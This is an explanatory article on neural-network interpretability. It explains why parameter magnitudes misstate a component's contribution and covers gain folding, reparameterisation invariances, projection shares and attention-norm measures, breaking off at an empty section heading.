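# Measuring What a Component of a Neural Network Contributes, as Opposed to How Large Its Parameters Are

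## What determines a component's effect: parameter, gain and signal

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are factors in those multiplications and terms in those additions. Engineers who want to shrink a network, and researchers who want to explain one, often ask how much a particular part matters. The parameters are the easiest evidence to collect, because reading them doesn't require running the network, but they can be badly misleading. A factor affects the output only through the signal it multiplies, and later layers may amplify, shrink or cancel the product.

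A weighted sum of two signals is enough to show the problem:

y = 1·p + 0.1·q

Here p and q are numbers inside a network that vary from input to input. Over some dataset, p has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, while q has mean 40 and standard deviation 30. The root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared value, measures a signal's typical size, ignoring its sign. Its square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, so p has RMS 0.5 and q has RMS √(40² + 30²) = 50. Multiplying these RMS values by the coefficients gives the following.

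| | 1·p | 0.1·q |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 0.1 |
| RMS of the signal | 0.5 | 50 |
| Mean of the term | 0 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the term | 0.5 | 3 |
| RMS of the term | 0.5 | 5 |

The coefficient on q is ten times smaller than the coefficient on p, and the term it produces is ten times larger.

Each term is the output of a component, which is any part of a network whose output an observer can isolate, from a single weight to a whole layer. The coefficients 1 and 0.1 are gains. A gain is the factor by which a parameter or module multiplies the signal passing through it. In this sum, each gain equals the parameter's nominal value, the number stored for it, but the two often differ. Activations are the numbers a network computes for each input, and signal scale is the typical size of the activations that a parameter multiplies. A component's contribution is what it adds to the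 sum, which is its gain times its signal.

In real networks, most signals are vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and their scale is reported as either the RMS of the entries or the norm (the vector's Euclidean length). For a vector of n entries, the norm is √n times the RMS, so a vector of 4,096 entries with RMS 1 has norm 64. To interpret a reported signal scale, readers need to know which measure was used and on which dataset.

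Statisticians met the same difficulty in linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of measured variables. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, points out that a raw coefficient depends on the variable's unit. The coefficient of a person's height, for example, grows a hundredfold when the unit changes from centimetres to metres. She also describes three kinds of importance that Achen distinguished in a book on interpreting regression. "Theoretical importance" is the raw coefficient, provided the variable has a natural scale. "Level importance" is the coefficient times the variable's mean. "Dispersion importance" is the standardised coefficient, which is the raw coefficient multiplied by the variable's standard deviation and divided by that of the outcome. For p and q, the raw coefficients are 1 and 0.1, and the level importances are 0 and 4.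 If p and q vary independently, y has a standard deviation of about 3.04, and the dispersion importances are about 0.16 and 0.99. Grömping doubts that standardising gives the right answer in general, and she finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of the many measures in use.

### The residual stream and its normalisation

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is largely a sum of the same kind with many more terms. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, the embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers transform each token's vector separately. A final matrix converts the last vector into logits, the scores for candidate next tokens, which a further step turns into probabilities.

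Each layer computes an update and adds it to a running total, the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream when it takes the stream as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output back. An attention layer's output is exactly the sum of the outputs of its heads, which work in parallel. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over neurons, each of which adds its activation times a fixed vector of outgoing weights. Each of these summands is a contribution in the same sense as 0.1·q.

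Between the stream and each layer stands a normalisation step. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) gives the arrangement that it calls the modern standard in large language models:

x_next = x + F(LN(x))

where x is the stream, F the layer and LN the normalisation. The layer works on a normalised copy while the stream itself goes on unnormalised. Two versions of the step are common. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, write theirs, RMSNorm, as

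output_i = g_i · a_i / RMS(a), with RMS(a) = √((a₁² + … + a_n²) / n)

The older LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation. Both methods multiply each entry by its own learned gain g_i, which starts training at 1. The RMS in this formula is computed over the entries of one vector for one input, whereas the RMS of p and q was computed over a dataset.

The vector (1, 7) has an RMS of 5, so an RMSNorm with gains of 1 turns it into (0.2, 1.4), and it gives the same output for (10, 70). A layer behind an RMSNorm therefore receives the proportions within the stream but not its overall size. This means that the importance of a component's contribution depends on the rest of the stream. If a component adds a vector of RMS 5 at right angles to a stream of RMS 10, its share of the normalised vector has RMS 0.45. If the stream has RMS 100, the share has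 RMS 0.05, even though the component's parameters and input can be identical in the two cases.

The normalisation divisor also changes from token to token. Elhage and colleagues handle this by merging the fixed parts of the normalisation into neighbouring weight matrices and treating the rest as a variable rescaling. They accept that this makes paths through different sets of layers harder to compare.

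### Explicit and implicit gains

Some gains have their own parameter, most commonly the entries g_i of a normalisation layer. The layer applies them to a vector it has just scaled to RMS 1, which removes much of the problem of signal scale, although one entry of the vector can still be far larger than the rest. In a few models, such a gain nearly equals the size of the contribution. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, two openly released language models that also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the stream. If all the gains of this output normalisation equal 0.3, the layer's contribution has RMS 0.3 on every input, whatever the weights inside the layer.

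Other designs multiply a whole branch (the path from the stream through a layer and back) by a learned factor. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) proposes a single multiplier at the end of each branch, starting at 1/√d or smaller in a network of d blocks. For 100 blocks that is at most 0.1, so a small stored number may reflect little more than the network's depth. LayerScale, from *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021), uses one factor per channel (per entry of the vector), each starting at a small value. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues transformer variants, including DenseFormer, which uses learned weights to average the outputs of all earlier layers. Hyper-connections, the subject of *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), replace the plain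 residual sum with a wider structure that has learned gates for reading and writing. In all of these designs, one gate may be 0.1 and another 1, but comparing them means as little as it did for p and q until someone measures the signals they multiply.

A gate can also depend on the input, in which case no stored number equals the gain. *What Layers When* (2025) computes its gate by taking a weighted sum of the stream, adding a bias, and applying a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bias starts at 5 and the weights start near zero, so the initial gain is about 0.993. Doubling the bias to 10 would raise that gain by less than one per cent.

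Attention weights are input-dependent gains as well. For each token, a head computes a set of weights that sum to 1 over the tokens it can attend to, multiplies each of those tokens' value vectors by its weight, and adds up the results. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of norm 0.5 yields a vector of norm 0.45, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of norm 50 yields one of norm 5. Ranking tokens by their attention weights therefore ignores the norms of the value vectors, as well as the matrix that the head applies to the sum before adding it to the residual stream.

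That matrix also has a gain, but it is implicit because no single entry plays the role of the coefficient 0.1. The gain of a matrix W on a signal x is the ratio ‖Wx‖ / ‖x‖, which varies with the direction of x. For example, a matrix that doubles the first entry of a vector and multiplies the second by 0.05 has gain 2 on signals along the first axis and 0.05 on signals along the second. We therefore can't infer much about the matrix's effect from its largest entry without knowing which signals it receives.

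The gain along a path is the product of its weights, so a weight of 3 followed by a weight of 0.01 passes on 0.03 of the signal, while 0.2 followed by 5 passes on all of it. In *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, Song and Li (2019) object on these grounds to ranking a network's inputs by the size of their first-layer weights. They argue that multiplying the weights along each path is better but still breaks down in deeper networks, because a neuron's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance when the neuron is inactive. A ReLU neuron, for instance, outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so even a large outgoing weight then has no effect.

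### Three questions in one

"How much does this component contribute?" runs together three questions, and they can have different answers even in a sum of two terms.

It may ask how large a signal the component adds. For p and q the answer is RMS 0.5 and RMS 5.

Sensitivity measures how much the output responds to a small change, so a reported sensitivity has to specify which quantity changes. Suppose y = p + 0.1q, where p has an RMS of 0.5 and q has an RMS of 50. Raising p by one unit raises y by 1, ten times as much as raising q by one unit. If the gain changes instead, q has the larger effect. Adding 0.01 to the coefficient of q changes y by an RMS of 0.5, while adding 0.01 to the coefficient of p changes it by an RMS of only 0.005.

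Another question is what would be lost without the component. This concerns its effect, the change in the network's output or loss (the error score that training minimises) when someone alters the component. Setting the term 0.1·q to zero changes y by RMS 5. Fixing it at its average of 4 changes y by RMS 3, because this removes only its variation. For p, both procedures change y by RMS 0.5.

Measures of a component's effect disagree even more when its term is large and constant. Suppose q equals 40 on every input, so that its term is always 4, and a later step outputs "yes" when y is above zero and "no" otherwise. The constant term is eight times as large as the typical size of p. Yet a small change in q has practically no effect on the output, because y stays close to 4, which is eight standard deviations of p above zero. Setting the term to zero leaves y = p, and if p is symmetric around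 zero, about half of the outputs change to "no". Replacing the term with its average changes no outputs, because the term always equals its average.

Size can also overstate importance in a transformer because later computation can remove what a component adds. A component that adds the same number to every entry of the residual stream may add a very long vector. But if LayerNorm precedes every later layer and the final matrix, it removes that vector each time by subtracting the average, so the logits don't change. Other components may also cancel what a component adds. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons remove what earlier layers wrote by adding its negative.

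Existing methods follow the same division. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of language models, distinguishes three kinds. Magnitude analysis scores a component by the size of its weights or activations, gradient detection takes the derivative of an output with respect to the component, and causal attribution replaces the component's output and records the change. Magnitude analysis takes little compute, but the survey treats it as a first screening because high activation does not guarantee that the output depends on the component.

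All three answers depend on the dataset, the output measure and the baseline. On a dataset where q has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the term 0.1·q has RMS 0.1 and is the smaller of the two. If no input in the dataset requires a component's function, the component is inactive and will score near zero on every measure. The output measure matters because a component that raises all logits by the same amount changes the logits but not the probabilities. The baseline is the value that the component's output is compared with, such as zero, its average, or its value on another input.

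In practice, the analysis starts by making the parameters comparable, because some differences in stored values are rescalings that do not change the network's behaviour. The next step is to measure the size of the signal that each component adds, and then the part of that signal that reaches the output directly. Derivatives then predict the effects of small changes with little computation. Removing or replacing components comes last, because it takes the most computation and tests those predictions.

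## Parameter differences that leave the network unchanged

Two networks can have very different parameters and still return the same output for every input. In the simplest case, one network multiplies a signal by 100 in one layer and divides it by 100 in the next, while the other does neither. Other changes that preserve the output mix the entries of a matrix so that hardly any keeps its value. Comparing parameter values therefore makes sense only after converting the parameters to a common form.

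### Four rewritings

A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, t), where t is its weighted input. For any positive λ, max(0, λt) equals λ·max(0, t), so the next weight can undo a scaling of the neuron's input. Take a neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3:

3·max(0, 2x) = 0.03·max(0, 200x)

Both sides equal 6x for positive x and zero otherwise. On the left the incoming weight is smaller than the outgoing weight, and on the right it is more than 6,000 times as large. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule as (u, v) → (λu, v/λ), where u holds the neuron's incoming weights and v its outgoing ones. The neuron's bias is also multiplied by λ. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) states the rule for any feed-forward ReLU network, with a separate λ for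 each hidden neuron, so a network with a thousand hidden neurons has a thousand free scaling factors.

Many language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and these lack the exact scaling property. The freedom survives in another form, though. The feed-forward layer of a Llama-type model computes

W_down(σ(W_gate·n) ⊙ (W_up·n))

where n is the normalised stream, σ is a smooth function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The output of W_up passes through no nonlinearity. Multiplying one row of W_up by 100 and dividing the matching column of W_down by 100 therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged.

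The next rewriting concerns the learned gains γ of a normalisation layer. If a matrix W reads the layer's output, then

W(γ ⊙ n) = W′n, with W′ = W·diag(γ)

where n is now the vector after the division and diag(γ) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A model with matrix W′ and all gains equal to 1 computes the same function as the original. For example, gains of (0.1, 1) followed by a matrix row (20, 1) amount to the row (2, 1). The channel with the gain of 0.1 has twice the weight of the other one.

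Attention heads allow a much larger change. A head's output is the attention-weighted sum of the terms W_O·W_V·x, where x is an attended token's normalised vector, W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the head's output matrix. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) inserts an invertible matrix S and its inverse between the two:

(W_O·S)(S⁻¹·W_V) = W_O·W_V

Suppose W_V and W_O both equal the 2×2 identity matrix, and S has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new output matrix is S, the new value matrix is S⁻¹, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and their product is still the identity. One entry of the value matrix has changed from 0 to −1, so a procedure that deletes the entries smallest in absolute value would delete it in the first version and keep it in the second. In a head with 128-dimensional value vectors, S contains 16,384 numbers, and almost any choice of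 them leaves the product unchanged. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output determines only the product of the two matrices.

Some architectures narrow this freedom. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one value matrix, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that all heads in a group must use the same S when the matrices have full rank. The query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, allow a similar change of basis. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that this change can be restricted by position encodings such as RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The numbering of the heads is also arbitrary, because reordering them only reorders the terms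 of a sum. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this symmetry alongside the changes of basis.

The fourth rewriting is possible because the output of a normalisation layer does not depend on the overall size of its input. If a matrix's output goes straight into such a layer, the scale of the matrix has no effect. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise their layer outputs, so multiplying the last matrix of a layer by 10 would not change any prediction. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that if a normalisation layer precedes the final matrix, rescaling the last stream vector cannot reduce the loss.

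The stream of a transformer with the standard placement of normalisation, known as pre-norm, can therefore be rescaled without changing the output. Multiplying the embeddings and the last matrix of every layer by 10, along with any bias added there, makes the stream ten times larger throughout. Each layer still receives the same normalised vector, so the logits stay the same. Multiplying the last matrix of only one layer by 10 changes the function, because it raises that layer's share of the stream. In real implementations the logits match only approximately, because the normalisation adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. This constant matters when the vector is very small.

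### Folding the gains, step by step

Analysts use folding more often than any other rewriting because it removes a whole set of parameters from the comparison. The steps below assume that matrices multiply column vectors. With row vectors, the gains multiply the rows of each matrix.

1. Recover the actual gains. If the model stores each gain as an offset from 1, add 1 to the stored value.
2. List every matrix that reads the normalised vector. In an attention layer these are the query, key and value matrices. In a Llama-type feed-forward layer they are W_gate and W_up, and after the final normalisation it is the matrix that produces the logits. If the model uses that last matrix for the embeddings as well, give the logits a separate copy first, since folding would otherwise alter the embeddings.
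3. Multiply column j of each of these matrices by the gain γ_j.
4. If the normalisation layer also adds a bias vector β, add W·β to the bias of each reading layer, using the old W.
5. Set the gains to 1 and the bias β to 0.
6. For LayerNorm, remove the subtraction of the average. From each embedding, each bias added to the stream and each column of a matrix that writes to the stream, subtract the average of its entries. Every stream vector then has an average of zero, so LayerNorm has nothing left to subtract.
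7. Run the old and new versions on the same inputs. The logits should differ only by rounding error.

Liu, Costello and Costello (2025), in *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm*, a company blog post, recommend storing a parameter ω and computing the LayerNorm gain as γ = ω + 1. They argue that this stores small departures from a gain of 1 more precisely, because floating-point numbers lie closest together near zero. They add that weight decay, which pulls each parameter a little towards zero at every training step, would then pull the gain towards 1. A stored 0 then means a gain of 1, but a reader who mistook the stored numbers for gains would think that the layer blocked its input entirely. According to the post, a Qwen release of September 2025 adopted one of its ideas, although in the post's own test, on a model with 500 million parameters, the differences were largely within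 noise.

Folding cannot remove the division by the vector's size, because the divisor depends on the input and no fixed matrix can replace that division. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the model must compute the divisor whenever it runs. Batch normalisation, an older method common in image networks, divides by fixed stored values after training, so it reduces to a linear map.

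Removing the division takes further training, which produces a different network. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 while replacing the divisors with fixed averages, one normalisation layer at a time. On held-out text from the fine-tuning collection, the loss was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than the best comparison model's. On another collection, The Pile, the largest model had an average loss of about 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Kanavalau and colleagues instead phased out all but the final division in small models during training. Validation loss was 0.7 to 1.5 per cent higher than in ordinary models. Each internal normalisation was reduced to a constant c and a set of gains, which could then be folded into the next matrix.

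Folding also requires a linear map directly after the gains. In Gemma 3, the gains on queries and keys and on each layer's output have no such map directly after them. An output gain multiplies a vector that is then added to the residual stream, and the next normalisation applies to the sum. The matrix before the gain cannot absorb it either, because the normalisation between them would cancel any change of scale. Output gains therefore limit the size of a layer's contribution, unlike the gains on its input. Query and key gains are partly interchangeable. Doubling every query gain and halving every key gain leaves the attention scores unchanged, so the overall size of either set means little without the other.

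### Testing a measure for invariance

These rewritings provide a test for any proposed measure of contribution. The test is to rank a network's components by that measure before and after a rewriting. If the ranking changes, the measure depends on how the parameters represent the network's function and is not measuring contribution.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, ran this test on two image classifiers, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-56. He multiplied each unit in the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. The logits changed by less than 0.00001. He used several scores to select the better half of the units before and after the rescaling. He then measured the overlap as the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either. Two random halves would overlap by about one third.

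| Score used to select units | Overlap, small network | Overlap, ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Variance of the unit's activation | 0.346 | 0.374 |
| Variance × squared norm of the outgoing weights | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random selection | 0.333 | 0.356 |

Ranking units by magnitude or activation variance did no better than chance at finding the same units again in a network that computed the same function. This happens because scaling a unit by s multiplies its variance by s² and divides the squared norm of its outgoing weights by s². The product of the two stays constant, but the variance alone can take any positive value.

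A factor range of 0.01 to 100 is severe, but even with factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlaps for magnitude and variance stayed below 0.4. Training itself may not produce such large differences in scale. When Asiaee removed half of the units from the ResNet-56 without any artificial rescaling, accuracy was 53.4 per cent using the invariant score and 52.6 per cent using the variance score. A score that fails the test can therefore work well on a particular trained network when the network's units happen to have similar scales, but it is not guaranteed to.

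Gonon and colleagues found the same pattern when they pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They propose an invariant score called path-magnitude. To score a weight, they multiply the weights along each path through the network that uses it, then add up the absolute values of these products. In the ReLU example, both weights score 6 in either version, since 2·3 = 200·0.03. Pruning by path-magnitude and by ordinary magnitude led to the same accuracy after retraining, for pruning rates between 10 and 80 per cent. When they first rescaled the trained network at random, magnitude pruning selected different weights and accuracy fell sharply, whereas path-magnitude selected the same weights by construction. The method covers skip connections and pooling, but not attention.

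A measure can pass the test without being a good one, as would a score that gives every component a 1. Path-magnitude also passes, but it uses no data. If p and q from the earlier sum y = 1·p + 0.1·q are inputs to a network, path-magnitude gives their weights scores of 1 and 0.1, even though q contributes more. Multiplying a parameter by its gradient also gives an invariant score, which does depend on the data.

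The test also rules out several measures that look more careful than reading off parameters.

| Measure | Rewriting that changes it | Version that stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A gain in a normalisation layer | Folding | The product W·diag(γ) |
| Norm of a head's value vector | A matrix S and its inverse inside the head | Norm after the head's output matrix |
| Norm of a contribution to the stream | Scaling everything written to the stream | Ratio to the norm of the stream |

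A measure must stay the same under every rewriting of the parameters that the architecture allows. For instance, folding doesn't change the matrix W_V·diag(γ), but S does. Neither folding nor S changes the product W_O·W_V·diag(γ). The last row of the table concerns comparisons between models, because scaling the whole stream multiplies all contributions by the same factor and doesn't change their order within one model.

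### Why redundant gains matter in training

Folding shows that the gains in a pre-norm model add nothing to what the model can compute. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers could therefore leave them out of Llama-type language models from the start. They call the list of gains in one normalisation layer a scale vector. Their one-billion-parameter model has 80,640 gains, roughly 0.008 per cent of its 1,028,065,024 parameters. These gains form 45 scale vectors of 1,792 entries each, two for each of the 22 layers and one before the final matrix.

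The removal experiment used a smaller model with 0.12 billion parameters. At the same peak learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, the version without gains finished with a loss about 0.028 higher than the standard model's. When the researchers searched for the best learning rate for that version, the gap shrank to about 0.015, so nearly half of the original difference came from a learning rate that suited one version better than the other. The best rate they found was 0.002, lower than the standard model's 0.004, so larger steps apparently do not make up for the missing gains. The gap is small in absolute terms, but Wang and colleagues equate the original 0.028 to a 1.4-fold saving in training tokens.

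Their explanation is that a gain changes the speed at which training moves the product of gain and weight. Consider a single gain γ and a single weight w, with the product a = γ·w and a target value a*. The error is r = a* − a. Under gradient descent on half the squared error, with very small steps, w changes at the rate γ·r and γ changes at the rate w·r. By the product rule, a changes at the rate

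(γ² + w²)·r

Without the gain, w alone would have to reach the target, changing at the rate r. Training starts with γ = 1 and, in the simplified model, w = 0, so both versions start at the same speed. The difference γ² − w² stays equal to 1, so γ² + w² exceeds 1 as soon as w leaves zero. When w reaches 1, γ is about 1.41 and the product moves three times as fast as a plain weight with the same error. Optimisation researchers call a factor that reshapes gradient steps like this a preconditioner.

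Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single linear map trained on normalised random inputs, the model with gains has the lower loss at every moment after the start. The proof assumes noiseless gradient descent in continuous time, but they trained their language models with AdamW, which already rescales each parameter's steps using past gradients. The proof therefore makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't establish that it explains the whole gap. Another experiment supports the general idea by giving the query, key and value matrices separate gains instead of one shared set. This adds no new functions, because all the gains can be folded into the matrices, but it still lowered the loss of the 0.12-billion-parameter model.

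Liu and colleagues derive a similar amplification for the product of gain and weight but regard it as a hazard. They found average gains of up to about 300 in some normalisation layers of Gemma 3, while those in OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi-4 lay between 0 and 1. The causes they suggest for the large gains include amplified steps and the fact that developers often apply weight decay to the matrices but not to the gains, so that the gains take over magnitude that the matrices lose. They did not reproduce the effect in an experiment. Even a gain of 300 on the input side of a matrix can have little effect if the weights it multiplies are small.

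Whether to apply weight decay to a gain also depends on the gain's position. Wang and colleagues separate input-side gains, which feed directly into a linear map, from output-side gains, such as those on a layer's finished output or on queries and keys. Weight decay on input-side gains doesn't restrict what the model can compute, because the next matrix can compensate. Their analysis of noisy training suggests that this decay also keeps the gain and the matrix in balance, and that without it the gains can grow without limit and make the loss surface steeper. Weight decay on an output-side gain shrinks the component's contribution. In experiments with Gemma-type models of 0.5 billion parameters, applying decay to input-side gains and exempting output-side gains each improved the results.

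The size of a network's parameters can affect training even when it doesn't affect the output. If a normalisation layer follows a matrix, multiplying the matrix by 10 leaves the loss unchanged but divides its gradient by 10. Under plain gradient descent, each step's proportional change to the matrix is then a hundredth of what it was, because the step is ten times smaller and the matrix ten times larger. Two models that differ only in this scaling give identical outputs, but their outputs would diverge with further training.

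Measuring a parameter's role in training therefore requires a different experiment from measuring its role in the finished function. If a developer folds all the gains of a trained pre-norm model with RMSNorm into its matrices, the outputs stay the same and the gains are no longer needed. Setting the gains to 1 without adjusting the matrices usually changes the outputs. Setting them to 0 gives every layer a vector of zeros as input, and a model without biases then gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. None of these three operations could have revealed the loss increase of 0.015 to 0.028 that Wang and colleagues found when they trained a model without gains from the start.

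## Measuring the size of the signal a component adds

Folding the gains or changing the basis inside an attention head alters the stored parameters but not the vector that the component adds to the residual stream. That vector is the component's contribution, and measuring it requires running the network on a dataset.

### From a recorded vector to three ratios

The measurement has five steps.

1. Choose the texts and the token positions.
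2. Record the component's output at the point where it enters the sum, after every factor that still applies to it. For an attention head, this means after the output matrix. For a gated branch, it means after the gate.
3. Record the sum before and after the addition. The difference should equal the recorded vector, or the total of the recorded vectors if several components write at once. A mismatch often means that the recording missed a bias or a multiplier.
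4. If LayerNorm precedes every later layer and the final matrix, subtract from each vector the average of its own entries, because LayerNorm would remove it anyway.
5. Compute the vector's norm for each token and compare it with the norm of the sum. Average over tokens only after that.

The norm alone is hard to interpret, because rescaling a whole pre-norm stream changes the norm without changing the logits. Ratios avoid this problem. Let c be the contribution, x the stream just before the addition, and y the complete sum to which c belongs. The dot product c·y multiplies the matching entries of c and y and adds the products.

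relative norm = ‖c‖ / ‖x‖

cosine with the stream = c·x / (‖c‖ ‖x‖)

projection share = c·y / ‖y‖²

The relative norm compares only lengths, and the cosine compares only directions. The cosine is 1 if the contribution points the same way as the stream, 0 if the two are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The projection share combines length and direction. The shares of all the terms in a sum add up to 1, because the dot products c·y add up to y·y, which equals ‖y‖².

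Suppose three components add the vectors (10, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 0). The sum is (6, 3), with norm √45 ≈ 6.71.

| | (10, 0) | (0, 3) | (−4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Norm divided by the norm of the sum | 1.49 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Cosine with the sum | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.89 |
| Projection share | 1.33 | 0.20 | −0.53 |

Each share is the product of the two numbers above it. The vector (−4, 0) is longer than (0, 3), but its share is negative because it shortens the sum, which would have norm 10.4 without it. The share of (10, 0) exceeds 1 because (−4, 0) cancels part of that vector. Shares can't be read as percentages when some of them are negative. For example, if (10, 0) and (−9, 0) were the only two terms, their shares would be 10 and −9.

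The relative norm also depends on the order of the additions. In the order listed, (0, 3) is added to a stream of norm 10, so its relative norm is 0.30. If (−4, 0) is added before it, the stream has norm 6 and the relative norm of (0, 3) is 0.50. The projection share of (0, 3) is 0.20 in either order.

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, proposed the projection share as a measure of both direction and relative size. They applied it to BERT, an older language model trained to fill in masked words, on almost 900,000 tokens of European Parliament text. They split each token's vector into the original embedding, the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the accumulated biases. The feed-forward outputs had a share of 0.4 or more in most layers, while the attention outputs' average share never exceeded 0.3. The embedding had the largest share at first, but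 its share fell to 0.045 by the last layer.

Part of the gap in size between attention and feed-forward outputs may come from their position. BERT is a post-norm model, which normalises the stream after every addition, so each later normalisation rescales every earlier contribution through its division and gain. Within a layer, the feed-forward output comes last and passes through one fewer normalisation than the attention output. Mickus and colleagues think this probably affects the magnitudes.

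The biases made up as much as 23 per cent of the final vector, although they are stored constants and vary between tokens only through the normalisation. A term can therefore have a large share while carrying almost no information about the input. Subtracting each vector's average over the dataset before computing the shares corrects for this, and the shares still sum to 1. In the earlier example, where a constant 4 is added to p (RMS 0.5, mean 0), the constant's share over the dataset is 16/16.25 ≈ 0.98. After the subtraction, its share is 0 and p's is 1.

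### Attention weights and the vectors they multiply

For many years, the attention weight was the usual measure of how much one token contributes to another. The vector that a head adds for token j is

α_j · f(x_j), with f(x_j) = W_O(W_V·x_j + b_V)

where α_j is the attention weight, W_V and W_O are again the head's value and output matrices, and b_V is the value bias. As with any gain, a small weight on a long vector f(x_j) can add more than a large weight on a short one.

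In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) introduced the norm of α·f(x) as a measure to replace the attention weight α. They ran BERT-base (12 layers of 12 heads) on 992 Wikipedia sequences averaging 122 tokens. Each sequence had two paragraphs, with a separator token after each paragraph. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put large weights on the separators, even though changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions of masked words.

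The norms explain much of this puzzle. Separators, commas and full stops had high weights, but the vectors the heads added for them were generally small. Kobayashi and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between the weight α and the norm of f(x), which is −1 if a larger weight always goes with a smaller norm and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Token | Rank correlation of weight and norm |
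|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Opening token of the sequence | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head cannot set them all to zero when no token is useful. Putting most of the weight on a token with a short vector has nearly the same effect, and the measurements support the interpretation that heads use the separator this way.

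For most words the correction is smaller. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the norm of f(x) was 22 per cent of its mean, although in the most variable head the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Common words tended to have shorter vectors f(x). The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the norm of f(x) was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, these correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

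Kobayashi and colleagues compared the two measures by training German-to-English translation systems and using the attention from English to German words to guess which words correspond. They checked the guesses against pairs marked by human annotators. Choosing the German word with the largest added vector could match the annotations better than choosing the one with the largest attention weight. This supports the norm as a measure of where a head gets its information, but it doesn't test how much that information affects the output.

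Norms also don't show how the added vectors combine. Ten vectors of norm 1 can add up to a vector of norm 10 or cancel completely, so it is useful to report a token's projection share in the head's output alongside its norm. The value bias b_V causes a smaller problem. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the bias adds the same vector to the head's output whichever tokens the head attends to, but the formula above divides it among the tokens in proportion to their weights.

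*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023), a later study by the same group, moves the biases into a separate term and follows each token's contribution through the rest of the layer. The feed-forward network makes this difficult because applying its nonlinear function to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron, the neuron outputs 1, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which sum to 3. The study instead uses integrated gradients, which moves all inputs together from zero to their actual values and adds up each input's effect along the way. In this example, it assigns 3 and −2 to the two tokens, which sum to the correct output of 1.

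With this method, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each step in a layer rearranges the tokens' contributions. They computed one minus the rank correlation between the contributions before and after the step, so 0 means the order did not change. The feed-forward networks averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, while the normalisation layers averaged 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. The surrounding residual connections and normalisation layers tended to weaken the changes made by the feed-forward networks, which Kobayashi and colleagues interpret as a sign of redundancy. They tested 13 models, but the two that generate text had only about 120 million parameters each.

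This cancellation limits what an analyst can conclude from measuring a vector only at the point where a component adds it. A feed-forward network may add a long vector that changes the mix of tokens considerably, and the next step may undo part of that change. The analyst has to repeat the measurement after the whole block to find out how much of the change remains.

A 2023 study still described plotting raw attention weights as a popular approach. These plots show which positions a head attends to, but the norm after the output matrix is a better measure of how much the head adds, and computing it takes one matrix multiplication per head. More recent studies of depth apply the same idea to whole attention and feed-forward layers.

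### Growth of the residual stream

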